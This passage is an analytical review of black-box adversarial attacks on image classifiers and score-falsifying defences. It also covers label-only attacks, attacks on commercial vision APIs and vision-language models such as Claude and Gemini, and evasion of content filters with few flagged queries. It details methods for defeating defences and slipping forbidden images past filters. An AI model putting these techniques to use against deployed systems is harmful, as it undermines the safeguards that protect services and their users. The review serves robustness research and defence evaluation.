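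*Certifiable Black-Box Attacks with Randomized Adversarial Examples* (2023) applies certification, normally used to prove a defence's robustness, to an attack. The attack searches for a distribution of altered images and guarantees that a random draw from it will fool the target with at least a chosen probability. Against a classifier smoothed with σ = 0.25, at least 87.20% of these distributions were guaranteed to succeed at least 90% of the time. According to the paper, this means that the classifier's certified accuracy, the share of images that are both correctly labelled and provably safe, can be at most 12.80%.

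Certified accuracy always refers to a particular distance, so the 12.80% limit applies only at distances as large as the attack's changes. Those changes had to be larger against the smoothed classifier than against an ordinary one. If an adversarial example lies at a distance of 3, the image can't have a certificate for 3, but it can still have a valid one for 0.32. Within a correctly computed radius, there would be no adversarial example for the attack to find.

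## Defences that alter the scores they return

Adding noise to an image sometimes changes the label the model gives it, which lowers accuracy. A defender can avoid this by classifying the image normally and then altering only the scores returned with the label. Several defences published since 2022 do this and greatly reduce the success of standard score-based attacks. But an attacker can get around the best-known one by changing the search slightly, and none of them changes which images the model misclassifies.

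### One comparison per query

Most tests of these defences use the Square attack, a random search that repeats a short loop:

1. Query the image and record its margin.
2. Change the colours in a randomly placed square patch, within the perturbation budget.
3. Query the altered image.
4. Keep the patch if the margin fell, and discard it otherwise.
5. Return to step 2 until the margin drops below zero or the queries run out.

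The patches get smaller as the attack goes on. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attack on Attackers*, ran this attack against an undefended CIFAR-10 network with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Accuracy fell from 94.78% to 39.38% after 100 queries and to 0.09% after 2,500.

The attacker decides whether to keep each patch by comparing two reported margins, and uses the label only to check whether the search is finished. A defender can therefore mislead the attacker without changing the label by reporting false margins, as long as they stay positive. Suppose an image has logits of 7 for cat and 2 for dog, and a patch lowers the cat logit to 6. The margin falls from 5 to 4, so the attacker should keep the patch. If the defender reports these margins as 1 and 2, the attacker discards it, although both images are still labelled cat.

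### Reversing the slope

Chen and colleagues built their defence, Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA), around this trick. It divides the range of possible margins into intervals of length τ and turns the slope around inside each one. For a true margin ℓ, the midpoint of its interval is

a = (⌊ℓ/τ⌋ + ½) · τ

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The linear version of AAA reports

ℓ' = a − α · (ℓ − a)

With the published settings of α = 1 and τ = 6, every margin between 0 and 6 has the midpoint 3. A true margin of 5 is reported as 3 − (5 − 3) = 1, and a true margin of 4 is reported as 2, so the reported margin rises as the attacker gets closer to the decision boundary.

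The reversal applies only within an interval. True margins of 7 and 5 are reported as 11 and 1, so an attacker who crosses from one interval into the next sees a large improvement and keeps the patch. The attack then gets stuck just below 6, where the reported margin is close to zero and steps towards the boundary raise it. It can still succeed if one patch takes the true margin from there to below zero.

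AAA is also designed to return well-calibrated confidences, so that the model is right on, say, 80% of the images to which it gives 80% confidence. After computing ℓ', it adjusts the logits in 100 small optimisation steps to bring the margin close to ℓ' and the top class's probability close to a calibrated value. These two targets can conflict, in which case the optimisation reaches a compromise. For example, a margin of 1 gives the runner-up 37% as much probability as the winner, so the winner can't have more than 73%, even if its calibrated value is higher.

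Chen and colleagues report these CIFAR-10 accuracies at a budget of 8/255, with 2,500 queries per image:

| Attack | No defence | Input noise | Adversarial training | Linear AAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.78% | 91.05% | 87.02% | 94.84% |
| Square | 0.09% | 49.15% | 67.44% | 80.59% |
| SignHunter | 0.04% | 47.82% | 66.79% | 76.71% |
| NES | 12.24% | 68.19% | 81.01% | 85.95% |
| Bandit | 41.03% | 41.65% | 76.25% | 78.36% |

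AAA was the best defence against all four attacks and did not reduce accuracy on clean inputs. The average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 3.52% to 2.46%, although some of this gain probably comes from the calibration step, which a defender could use without AAA. Under the Square attack, accuracy was 81.36% after 100 queries and the next 2,400 queries barely lowered it, which is consistent with the search getting stuck early.

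### Changing direction when the search stalls

An attacker who knows about linear AAA can simply look for higher reported margins. Chen and colleagues tried this with 100 queries, and accuracy fell from 81.36% to 57.31%. They responded with a second version, which adds a sine wave to the true margin:

ℓ' = ℓ − ατ · sin(π(1 − 2(ℓ − a)/τ))

With α = 0.7 and τ = 6, the reported margin falls from 6 to about 0.2 as the true margin falls from 6 to 4.3. It then climbs to about 5.8 as the true margin falls to 1.7, and drops to zero at the boundary. An attacker who always seeks lower reported margins gets stuck near a true margin of 4.3, and one who always seeks higher ones also gets stuck. In the same 100-query test, the sine version kept at least 76% accuracy whichever rule the attacker followed.

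But an attacker can switch rules during the search. In *Dashed Line Defense* (2026), Fu and colleagues alternated between searching for lower margins until 23 candidates in a row had failed and searching for higher margins until the search stalled again. They used the same ImageNet images, perturbation budget and 2,500-query limit as in their tests of input noise. On a WideResNet, reversing direction cut accuracy under linear AAA from 73.4% to 22.2%. On a RegNet, another image classifier, it cut accuracy under sine AAA from 61.7% to 41.5%.

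The shape of the two curves probably explains why the linear version suffers more. An attack on linear AAA gets stuck just below 6, and the reported margin rises all the way from there to the boundary, so one reversal is enough. With the sine version, the reported margin rises on both sides of the low point at 4.3, so the attacker may head towards the boundary or back towards 6. The attacker faces a similar choice at the high point at 1.7.

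Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026), in *Random Logit Scaling*, describe nearly the same tactic and call it the Pendulum attack. They added it to Square and attacked a CIFAR-10 network defended by sine AAA, with up to 10,000 queries. Plain Square succeeded on 45.80% of images. Switching direction after five failures raised this to 74.88%, and waiting for ten failures raised it to 81.42%. Successful Pendulum attacks took about 2,900 queries on average, compared with 115 for plain Square. This is one reason the sine version looked safe in a 100-query test.

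Chen and colleagues argue that a real attacker wouldn't know which defence was running and would have to use queries and effort to find out. That uncertainty protects against attacks built for one particular formula, but an attacker can reverse direction after a stall without knowing the defence. Fu and colleagues' results suggest that an attacker could do this routinely, because it made the attack only slightly weaker on two undefended networks. The reversing attack left 5.9% accuracy on the WideResNet, compared with 1.6% for plain Square, and 6.9% compared with 3.1% on the RegNet. The difference was larger on an undefended MaxViT, at 39.1% compared with 15.1%.

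### Dashed Line Defense

Fu and colleagues concluded that a smooth curve will always have stretches that an attacker can follow in one direction or the other. Their own defence breaks the curve into fragments. For a true margin ℓ, let b be the start of its interval (ℓ rounded down to a multiple of τ) and r = ℓ − b. The defence reports one of two values:

high: b + hτ + (1 − h) · r
low: b + hτ − h · r

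On the high branch, the reported margin falls along with the true one. On the low branch, it rises as the true margin falls. Fu and colleagues cut each interval into 50 narrow strips that use the two branches alternately. With their settings of τ = 6 and h = 0.3, each strip is 0.12 wide, and four neighbouring margins look like this:

| True margin | Branch | Reported margin |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1 | High | 5.37 |
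| 5.0 | Low | 0.30 |
| 4.9 | High | 5.23 |
| 4.8 | Low | 0.36 |

An attacker looking for lower values accepts the step from 5.1 to 5.0, but can then make no further progress because every smaller true margin in the interval has a higher reported value. An attacker who reverses direction and looks for higher values reaches the high branch, for instance at 4.9, but there has to move away from the boundary to find them.

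The theoretical guarantee covers a randomised version, which picks the high branch with probability p at every query. It needs three assumptions: the image starts with a margin of at least τ, each candidate lies within a fixed distance of the current image, and a step of that size changes the margin by less than some amount s. The chance that the standard search ever succeeds, even with unlimited queries, is then at most

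p^⌊(τ − s)/s⌋

The bound follows from the number of steps an attack needs. If each step lowers the margin by less than s, the attacker needs at least ⌊(τ − s)/s⌋ accepted images before the boundary is within reach. All of them must land on the high branch, because one accepted image on the low branch ends the search. With τ = 6 and p = 0.5, the bound is 1 in 2,048 for s = 0.5 but 1 in 2 for s = 3.

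In the experiments, plain Square beat the randomised version on 29.8% of the WideResNet images. Either many images started with a margin below 6, or Square's patches changed the margin greatly, so we can infer little about this attack from the theorem.

Fu and colleagues also point out a serious weakness in the randomised version. An attacker can send the same image repeatedly until two different values appear. The larger value comes from the high branch, which falls whenever the true margin does, so the attacker can follow it to the boundary. Seeing both values takes three queries per image on average at p = 0.5, although the paper overestimates this as five. Fu and colleagues therefore recommend the deterministic version, which gives the same answer each time for the same image. They argue that the theorem holds approximately for this version because the two did about equally well in their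 tests.

### A lowest accuracy of 60.9%

Fu and colleagues tested their defence against four search rules. These are the WideResNet accuracies, with the deterministic version in the last column:

| Search rule | No defence | Linear AAA | Sine AAA | Dashed Line Defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Square | 1.6% | 73.4% | 52.4% | 72.3% |
| Reverse when stuck | 5.9% | 22.2% | 36.8% | 71.9% |
| Accept worse candidates half the time | 36.4% | 70.8% | 55.8% | 64.8% |
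| Simulated annealing | 58.1% | 61.9% | 55.9% | 60.9% |

Simulated annealing accepts many bad candidates at first and fewer later, which can help a search that is stuck to move on. It produced the lowest accuracy for Dashed Line Defense, 60.9%. Fu and colleagues treat this result as the defence's worst case and describe it as the equilibrium of a game between attacker and defender.

But simulated annealing left the undefended network at 58.1% accuracy, while plain Square left it at 1.6%. An attack that fails on more than half of the images without a defence can't show how much a defence contributes. All four accuracies in the last row lie between 55.9% and 61.9%, so they mostly reflect the limits of the attack. The pattern is the same on MaxViT, where annealing left 78.0% without a defence and 81.4% with one.

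Annealing's settings help explain why it did so badly, since they make the search almost random for much of a 2,500-query budget. At the starting temperature of 25, a candidate that raises the margin by 5 has an 82% chance of being accepted. The temperature falls by 0.3% per step, so that chance is still about 41% after 500 steps.

Dashed Line Defense resists reversal, which lowered its accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Its true minimum accuracy could still be far below 60.9%, because its two branches return margins in separate ranges. With τ = 6 and h = 0.3, every reported margin between 0 and 1.8 comes from the low branch, and every one between 1.8 and 6 comes from the high branch. An attacker who knows both settings can therefore calculate the true margin from the reported one. A reported margin of 0.30 corresponds to a true margin of (1.8 − 0.30)/0.3 = 5.0, and a reported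 margin of 5.23 corresponds to (5.23 − 1.8)/0.7 = 4.9. The plain Square attack could then run on the true margins, as if there were no defence.

None of the four search rules tries to recover the original margins, so the success rate of this approach is unknown. An attacker who didn't know the defence's settings would have to estimate them, perhaps by trying different values on recorded answers until the recovered margins changed smoothly from one image to the next. If the service returns probabilities, the difference between their logarithms gives the same margin. The linear form of AAA is even easier to undo, because applying its formula twice returns the original value. For example, 5 becomes 1, and 1 becomes 5. AAA's calibration step makes the recovery somewhat less exact, because the margin it returns only approximates the target.

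### Random logit scaling

Dashtbani and colleagues propose multiplying all the logits by a random positive number m, drawn afresh for each query. They drew m uniformly, either between 0.5 and 10 or between 0.5 and 1,000. Because m is positive, the order of the classes and the label stay the same.

Suppose an image has a margin of 5 and the first draw is 0.6, so the attacker sees a margin of 3. A good patch lowers the true margin to 4, but the next draw is 6 and the attacker sees 24. The attacker discards the patch, and will discard most other good ones too, because few draws are as small as the first. With up to 10,000 queries and an L∞ budget of 0.05, these were the success rates against a CIFAR-10 network:

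| Attack | No defence | Input noise of 0.02 | m up to 10 | m up to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 99.48% | 88.42% | 79.36% | 73.03% |
| Bandit | 100% | 54.92% | 25.73% | 1.56% |
| Square | 100% | 79.02% | 59.85% | 43.05% |
| SignHunter | 100% | 60.27% | 18.83% | 17.85% |

Those results come from 1,000 test images. When Dashtbani and colleagues ran Square on all 10,000, it succeeded on 69.3% with m up to 10 and 53.0% with m up to 1,000. The increase of about ten points over the smaller test is too large to be due to chance in which images were chosen. The larger test may also have counted images that the network misclassifies without an attack, but that would explain only part of the increase.

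Dashtbani and colleagues tested an adaptive attacker that averages repeated queries. With ten repeats per candidate and at most 1,000 candidates, Square's success rate rose from 40.48% to 55.48% for m up to 10, but only from 36.34% to 42.53% for m up to 1,000. Against input noise of 0.01, the same averaging raised it from 56.76% to 82.70%. They acknowledge that enough repeats would remove the effect of the scaling.

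An attacker may not need any repeats. Dashtbani and colleagues assume that the service returns the scaled logits, and multiplying all the logits by the same number doesn't change their proportions. Take logits of 5, 3 and 1. The margin is 2, the distance from the highest to the lowest is 4, and the ratio is 0.5. If m is 8, the logits become 40, 24 and 8, and the ratio is 16/32, which is still 0.5. The ratio drops below zero exactly when the label changes, so an attacker could minimise it instead of the margin and never notice the random scaling. This works with three or more classes. (With two, the ratio is always 1 until the label changes.)

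If the service returns probabilities, the attacker can take logarithms first, unless the probabilities have rounded to 0 and 1. Large values of m cause this rounding, which is the same saturation that hides gradients in distilled networks. The calibration results suggest that it happened on a large scale. The network was 95.53% accurate, and its calibration error with m up to 1,000 was 4.48%. An equally accurate model that assigned 100% confidence to every image would have an error of 4.47%. With m in this range, an honest user learns almost nothing from the returned scores beyond the label.

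### Gradient Confusion

Javeri and colleagues wanted to avoid randomness, because an attacker can average it away. Their Gradient Confusion Defense returns altered probabilities that should point attackers in a consistently wrong direction. Let f be the gap between the two highest true probabilities and f̃ the same gap in the returned ones. The defender looks for returned probabilities ỹ, close to the true ones ŷ, that

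minimise ⟨∇ₓf, ∇ₓf̃⟩ subject to ‖ŷ − ỹ‖₁ ≤ ξ

The inner product ⟨ , ⟩ is positive when the two gradients point in similar directions, zero when they are at right angles and negative when they oppose each other. The distortion budget ξ limits the total change to the probabilities, and Javeri and colleagues set it to 0.5. A final step restores the original label if the optimisation has changed it.

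This problem is hard to solve exactly because the gradient of f̃ depends on what the defence returns for neighbouring images as well as for the current one, and each of those outputs requires its own optimisation. Javeri and colleagues assume that the altered logits change with the image in the same way as the original ones. This lets them compute a target direction from the model's Jacobian and choose the probabilities that come closest to it. The extra computation adds about 15% to the time per query.

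Their CIFAR-10 tests again allowed 1,000 queries per image. The first three attacks in this table had an L∞ budget of 0.05, and BruSLe had an L0 limit:

| Attack | No defence | Random scaling | Sine AAA | Gradient Confusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 99.38% | 47.31% | 43.41% | 30.71% |
| Bandit | 98.03% | 25.11% | 38.08% | 28.12% |
| SignHunter | 98.97% | 21.06% | 32.09% | 14.53% |
| BruSLe | 79.78% | 51.77% | 66.78% | 38.59% |

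Attacks had the lowest success rate against Gradient Confusion in three of the four rows. Its advantage was less consistent on ImageNet, where the Square attack against ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, succeeded on 33.83% of images with Gradient Confusion and 26.74% with sine AAA.

Javeri and colleagues attribute the protection to the angle θ between the true gradient and the one the attacker sees. They prove that a small random step misleads the attacker with a probability of at least about θ/π. During Square attacks on ten CIFAR-10 images, they measured an average angle of 25° to 28°. At 28°, the theorem guarantees only that about 16% of comparisons are wrong. The false gradient also points mostly the right way, so a step along it has cos 28°, or 88%, of the effect of a step along the true one. On ten ImageNet images the angles were larger, many of them near 50°, but the average for every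 image stayed below 90°.

Angles this small should slow an attack, but they don't obviously explain why Square's success rate fell by more than two thirds. The returned scores may also jump between neighbouring images, because each score comes from a separate optimisation. If so, the defence would resemble Dashed Line Defense more than its theory suggests, and the angles would describe only part of what the attacker sees.

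With the defence, successful Square attacks on CIFAR-10 took 11 queries on average, compared with 112 without it, so the attack evidently worked almost at once or not at all. An attacker might therefore do better by restarting with new random patches every 50 queries or so than by continuing one search for 1,000 queries. Restarting would help only if the early successes depended on which random patches were drawn, rather than all coming from images that were already close to the decision boundary.

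### Adaptive attacks that were weaker than plain Square

Javeri and colleagues tried two adaptive attacks on ViT-B/16. One averaged ten repeated queries and succeeded on 24.04% of images. The other, the Pendulum attack with a switch after ten failures, succeeded on 30.12%. They take the higher figure as the worst case and compare it with 40.53% for AAA and 36.19% for random scaling.

The plain Square attack succeeded on 33.83% of images with the same network, more than either adaptive attack. That is the worst measured result for Gradient Confusion, so its lead over random scaling is a little over two percentage points instead of six.

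Neither averaging repeated queries nor Pendulum suits Gradient Confusion. The defence returns the same scores every time it sees the same image, so repeating a query ten times uses up the budget without adding information. AAA is deterministic too, and averaging lowered Square's success rate against it from 26.74% to 21.94%. Pendulum exploits the regular waves of sine AAA. An attack designed for Gradient Confusion might take wider steps, or train a substitute model on the returned scores to average out their errors over many images.

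The two newest defences are also not independent checks on each other, because Sadeghzadeh co-wrote both *Random Logit Scaling* and the Gradient Confusion paper. The evidence against AAA is stronger, because his groups and Fu and colleagues both weakened that defence on different datasets, using attacks that reverse direction.

### Attackers who ignore the scores

All these defences keep the model's original label. The decision boundary therefore stays where it was, and label-only and transfer attacks work as well as before.

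Developers mostly accept that these defences address only attacks that use the returned scores. Chen and colleagues say that AAA does not work against label-only or transfer attacks, and Dashtbani and colleagues say that random scaling is ineffective against label-only attacks. Fu and colleagues place label-only attacks outside the scope of their defence, and Javeri and colleagues limit their claims to score-based attacks. Chen and colleagues also warn that AAA would raise a model's measured accuracy under AutoAttack without making it more robust in the worst case.

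Substitute models can weaken AAA even when the attacker uses its scores. Chen and colleagues tested QueryNet, an attack that trains three substitutes on the target's answers and uses them to choose its queries. QueryNet needs a large supply of test images. After 100 queries, it reduced accuracy with AAA to 50.01%, compared with 81.36% under Square. AAA still helped considerably, since QueryNet reduced accuracy to 13.50% without a defence.

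The defenders' main argument is about cost. Label-only attacks usually need thousands of queries, while score-based attacks can succeed within dozens, so falsifying the scores removes the cheapest option. Chen and colleagues support this with a test of RamBo, a label-only attack, on their undefended CIFAR-10 network. Its results apply equally to the network with AAA, because the labels are the same. All the accuracies below are after 2,500 queries:

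| L2 limit | Square, no defence | Square, AAA | RamBo, with or without AAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18.75% | 92.63% | 94.78% |
| 1.0 | 2.22% | 90.01% | 94.74% |
| 1.5 | 0.31% | 82.38% | 94.10% |
| 2.0 | 0.02% | 72.99% | 69.50% |
| 2.5 | 0.01% | 63.46% | 10.38% |

Up to a limit of 1.5, the label-only attack, RamBo, barely works, and AAA protects the model at this query budget. At 2.0, RamBo is slightly more effective than Square against AAA. At 2.5, which is about 11 of the 255 steps per value if spread evenly, RamBo reduces accuracy to 10.38%, so the 63.46% measured with Square is irrelevant to how well AAA protects the model. Square is also the weakest choice of attack here, since an attacker could reverse direction when it stalls.

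### What honest users pay

Altered scores also mislead legitimate users. Dashtbani and colleagues mention medical decisions that need a high-confidence answer, and systems that treat a small gap between the top two classes' scores as a sign that an input is unfamiliar.

With Dashed Line Defense, two almost identical images with true margins of 5.0 and 4.9 get reported margins of 0.30 and 5.23. If only two classes matter, the user sees confidences of 57% and 99.5%, although the true confidence is about 99% for both. A smaller τ would reduce the distortion, but Fu and colleagues found that it also weakens the defence.

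Gradient Confusion changes the probabilities most. On 1,000 ImageNet images, the average L1 distance between the true and returned probabilities was 0.58, compared with 0.33 for random scaling, 0.28 for AAA and 0.11 for input noise. A distance of 0.58 means 29 percentage points of probability moved from some classes to others. It also exceeds the stated budget of 0.5, perhaps because the defence rescales the probabilities after optimisation and sometimes repairs the label.

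This objection is weakest against AAA, because AAA has a lower calibration error than the undefended model. But calibration is measured over many images, so a model's confidence can be right on average and still be too high on some images and too low on others.

A service whose users don't need scores could return only labels, which would prevent score-based attacks without misleading anyone. Falsified scores therefore make sense mainly for services whose users do need them, and those users are harmed most by the distortion. A defender can also combine falsified scores with adversarial training. Chen and colleagues added AAA to an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network and raised its accuracy under the Square attack from 67.44% to 80.13% at 8/255. Linear AAA alone reached 80.59% and was almost eight points more accurate on unaltered images, so adversarial training seems to add nothing in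 this test. It would help against an attacker who uses only labels, because it changes which images the model gets wrong.

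## Attacks that see only the label, and commercial models

Defences that falsify scores don't change the predicted class, so they do nothing against an attacker who reads only the class. Papernot and colleagues had already used labels to train substitute models, but Brendel, Rauber and Bethge pointed out in 2017 that nobody had shown this to work on images more complex than handwritten digits. Their own attack queries the target directly, without a substitute, and works on distilled networks and on commercial services that publish nothing about their models.

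### Starting from a misclassified image

Most attacks start at the original image and move away until the label changes. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, turned this around. Their Boundary Attack starts from an image that the model already misclassifies, which can be pure random noise, and moves it towards the original while keeping the label wrong. Each round has two steps:

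1. Take a small random step sideways, at the same distance from the original, and query the result. If the label is correct again, undo the step.
2. If the label is still wrong, take a small step towards the original and query again. Keep this step only if the label stays wrong.

The image therefore wanders along the decision boundary and gets closer to the original. The attack also uses the labels to choose its step size. If the boundary is nearly flat over the length of a sideways step, about half of these steps should leave the image misclassified. When far fewer do, the attack takes shorter steps.

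On ImageNet, the final changes were about as small as those found by attacks that use the gradient. But against a ResNet-50, the attack needed an average of 1.2 million queries to converge, whereas Carlini and Wagner's attack needed 16,000 forward passes and as many gradient computations. An attacker who only wants a change that people can barely see can stop much earlier.

### A binary search and a direction

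The Boundary Attack gets little information from a rejected step. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) uses rejected steps as well as accepted ones, and locates the boundary by binary search.

Take the cat-dog classifier again, with the original image at (0.6, 0.5), and suppose the attacker knows that (0.2, 0.3) gets the label dog. The boundary must cross the line between the two points. Each query tests the middle of the stretch that still contains it:

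| Query | Share of the way from the original | Point | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | (0.4, 0.4) | Dog |
| 2 | 0.25 | (0.5, 0.45) | Cat |
| 3 | 0.375 | (0.45, 0.425) | Dog |
| 4 | 0.3125 | (0.475, 0.4375) | Cat |
| 5 | 0.34375 | (0.4625, 0.43125) | Dog |

After five queries, the attacker knows that the label changes between 0.3125 and 0.34375 (it changes at exactly one third). Ten more queries would make the estimate about a thousand times as precise. But the last dog image still differs from the original by 0.1375 on the first pixel, which exceeds the budget of 0.1, so the attacker needs a better direction.

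HopSkipJump finds one by querying B points around the boundary point p:

v = (1/B) · Σ φ(p + δu) · u

Here each u is a random direction, δ is a small distance, and φ is +1 if the label is wrong and −1 if it is right. The formula resembles the NES gradient estimate, but uses a yes-or-no answer instead of the difference between two scores.

Suppose the attacker moves both pixels of the last dog image by 0.05, in all four combinations of up and down. The label is cat whenever the first pixel gets brighter and dog whenever it gets darker. The average direction therefore darkens the first pixel and leaves the second unchanged. The ideal direction also brightens the second pixel, so the estimate is off by about 27°. A step of 0.15 in the estimated direction, followed by another binary search back towards the original, still reduces the L2 distance from about 0.15 to 0.12. The nearest dog image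 is at a distance of 0.09.

On real images, HopSkipJump starts with 100 directions per round and uses more in later rounds. With 1,000 queries against a CIFAR-10 network, it reached a median L2 distance of 0.56, compared with 2.78 for the Boundary Attack. With 20,000 queries, the gap narrowed to 0.13 versus 0.27. About 70% of HopSkipJump's adversarial examples were within 8/255 of the original after 1,000 queries, while the Boundary Attack needed 20,000 queries to reach the same share.

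### Labels from distilled networks

The saturated probabilities of a distilled network don't affect a label-only attack, because the label depends only on which logit is largest. If the attack does worse on a distilled network than on an ordinary one, the decision boundary must have changed.

Brendel and colleagues ran the Boundary Attack on ordinary and distilled networks. Converted to L2 distances, with pixel values from 0 to 1, these are the median changes it needed:

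| Data | Ordinary network | Distilled network |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.68 | 1.81 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.13 | 0.20 |

FGSM failed on both distilled networks. The distances for ordinary and distilled networks differ by 8% on MNIST and about 50% on CIFAR-10, so Brendel and colleagues' description of them as fairly similar is true only for MNIST. Carlini and Wagner also found a larger increase on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, so distillation probably moved the decision boundary slightly farther from the CIFAR-10 images. But a change of 0.20, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, alters each value by less than one of its 255 steps.

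With an L∞ limit of 0.3, HopSkipJump succeeded on 86% of images against a distilled MNIST network after 1,000 queries and on 99% after 50,000. With enough queries, it did about as well as Carlini and Wagner's attack, which has access to the network's weights. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright write that distillation hardly affected the number of queries needed. On their undefended MNIST network, the median L∞ distance was 0.235 after 1,000 queries, so the attack stayed within 0.3 on at least half of the images.

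Against a network trained on PGD examples, the same attack succeeded on only 11.0% of images with perturbations of at most 0.3, even with 50,000 queries. A multi-step gradient attack succeeded on 7.4%. Distillation and adversarial training can both defeat a simple gradient attack, but a label-only attack succeeds much more often against distillation.

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright conclude that masked gradients, random gradients and non-differentiable steps do not hinder HopSkipJump. This conclusion is too broad for randomness, because the classifier they tested takes a majority vote over many random points near the image, which removes most of the randomness before the attacker sees the label. HopSkipJump did much worse in Byun and colleagues' tests, which added fresh noise to each query and took no vote. The attack uses binary search, which can go badly wrong if one label near the boundary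 is false.

### Attacks on commercial services, 2017 to 2022

A company that keeps its model private hides every gradient without any special defence. In 2016, Papernot and colleagues attacked services that had trained their models on the researchers' own data. Later attacks targeted models that companies had trained themselves.

Brendel and colleagues tried the Boundary Attack on two models from Clarifai, a computer-vision company. One recognised over 500 brands and the other over 10,000 celebrities. The service returned confidence scores, but the attack used only the top name. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the model gave a different name or none. The Clarifai models were harder to fool than ordinary ImageNet networks. Most of the successful attacks had a mean squared change between 0.001 and 0.01, which means a typical pixel value changed by roughly 8 to 25 on a scale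 of 0 to 255. Some left slightly visible noise. Brendel and colleagues show five attacked images for each model but give no success rate.

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, who introduced the NES attack in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, measured how the cost rises as a service reveals less. They attacked an ImageNet network that they ran themselves, with an L∞ limit of 0.05, and the model had to output a randomly chosen wrong class. Clarifai charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 predictions at the time, after the first 2,500, so one can also estimate what a median attack would have cost on a service with that price:

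| What the attacker sees | Success rate | Median queries | Cost at Clarifai's price |
|---|---|---|---|
| All probabilities | 99.2% | 11,550 | $22 |
| The top label and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 | $113 |
| The top label only | 90% | 2.7 million | $6,500 |

Hiding the scores made the attack need over 200 times as many queries, because it had to construct a score by adding noise to the image and counting how often the model still returned the target label. Later methods need far fewer, although Chen, Jordan and Wainwright still used tens of thousands of queries to get ImageNet images classified as a chosen class with changes that people can't see.

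Ilyas and colleagues also attacked Google Cloud Vision, which returned a varying number of labels with scores that were neither probabilities nor logits. They started from a photograph of a dog and altered it until it was within an L∞ distance of 0.1 of a picture of skiers. Google's model labelled the result "dog" with a score of 91%. This shows that such an attack was possible, but they reported a single image and used the returned scores, so it gives little evidence of how often the attack would work or what an attacker could do with labels alone.

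Four years later, *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) reported a 91% success rate against the same service, measured on 100 images. The attack crafted examples on 20 surrogate models and used Google's answers to adjust them. It needed an average of only 2.9 queries per image, with an L∞ limit of 12/255. The success criterion was lenient, because any new top label counted. In the skiing example, Google's labels included both "dog" and "dog like mammal", and swapping two such labels would count as a success without misleading anyone. Even so, hiding the gradient barely raised the number of queries, because the surrogates supplied most of the information.

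### Vision-language models in 2025 and 2026

Recent work on closed models mostly targets vision-language models, which answer questions about images in text. The attacker usually has a source image and a target image, and wants the model to describe the source as if it were the target. *Beyond Random Starts* (2026) explains the usual method, in which the attacker runs several public vision encoders (networks that turn an image into a list of numbers) and alters the source image slightly until its numbers resemble the target's. If the closed model processes images similarly, it will also mistake the source for the target.

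The attacker needs no queries to the target for this, but does need a lot of computation. According to the same paper, these attacks often take hundreds of steps, each with a forward and a backward pass through several encoders. The amount of computation also matters to people who use the perturbations for protection, for instance to keep automated systems from solving CAPTCHAs or recognising faces, because they may have many images to alter and don't know which models will process them.

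In the newest examples, *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) submitted altered images through the ordinary browser interfaces of Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and an OpenAI model that the paper calls both GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. All three commercial models described an altered image of a panda as a dog and one of a pizza as elephants in their natural surroundings. These are selected examples, so they show that transfer to such models can succeed completely, but not how often it does.

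Published success rates depend on the test conditions. *SGHA-Attack* (2026) cites a 2025 paper whose title claims a success rate of over 90% against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) lists a much lower result of 52.0, apparently a percentage success rate, for an earlier attack on GPT-4o. It ran that attack with several surrogates and random input variations because direct transfer worked less well on commercial models than on public ones. Its own attack did better than the earlier ones on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-5.4.

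The two GPT-4o figures, over 90% and 52%, don't necessarily conflict, because a larger perturbation budget or a looser definition of success raises the success rate. An image classifier returns either the correct label or a wrong one, but a vision-language model might describe an altered image of a panda as "a dog next to a panda". The evaluator has to decide whether the attack succeeds when the answer mentions the target, when it no longer mentions the source, or only when both are true. *Grounding-Driven Attack* also uses CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image, to measure how much the answers change. These measures differ too much to combine the published rates into one estimate of how vulnerable closed models are, but the rates do show that withholding the weights doesn't reliably stop transferred perturbations.

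### When some queries cost more than others

Direct attacks on closed models have become cheaper since 2017, at least when measured in total queries. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that this is the wrong measure for many real systems. Someone who wants to get a forbidden image past a content filter can upload any number of harmless pictures, but every image that the filter catches may bring the account closer to a ban. They therefore define the cost of an attack as

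cost = all queries × base cost + flagged queries × extra cost of a flag

where a flagged query is one that the model assigns to the class the attacker is trying to escape.

Label-only attacks cross the boundary constantly, so the filter flags many of their queries. These are the median numbers that Debenedetti and colleagues measured on ImageNet, treating the image's original class as the forbidden one:

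| Attack | Distance reached | All queries | Flagged queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | L2, 10 | 4,555 | 3,843 |
| HopSkipJump | L2, 10 | 1,752 | 953 |
| HopSkipJump | L∞, 8/255 | 3,591 | 1,789 |
| RayS | L∞, 8/255 | 328 | 244 |

RayS is a label-only attack that moves every pixel up or down by the same amount and flips the direction for a whole rectangle of pixels at a time. It needed a tenth as many queries as HopSkipJump, but 244 flagged queries could still be far more than enough to get an account banned.

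An attacker can cause fewer flags by making more queries. Suppose cat is the forbidden class in the binary search above, so two of the five queries are flagged for returning cat. If the attacker instead starts at the dog image and moves towards the original in steps of 1/32, the first 21 queries return dog and the 22nd returns cat. This search is just as precise and causes only one flag, but it takes more than four times as many queries.

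With this kind of search and a few other changes, RayS needed 103 to 181 flagged queries to reach 8/255 on three tasks, fewer than half as many as before, but its total queries rose by a factor of 2.1 to 3.4. The trade-off was much worse for L2 attacks. The version of HopSkipJump with the fewest flagged queries reduced their number by a third to a half but needed hundreds of times as many queries in total, and Debenedetti and colleagues doubt this would be practical.

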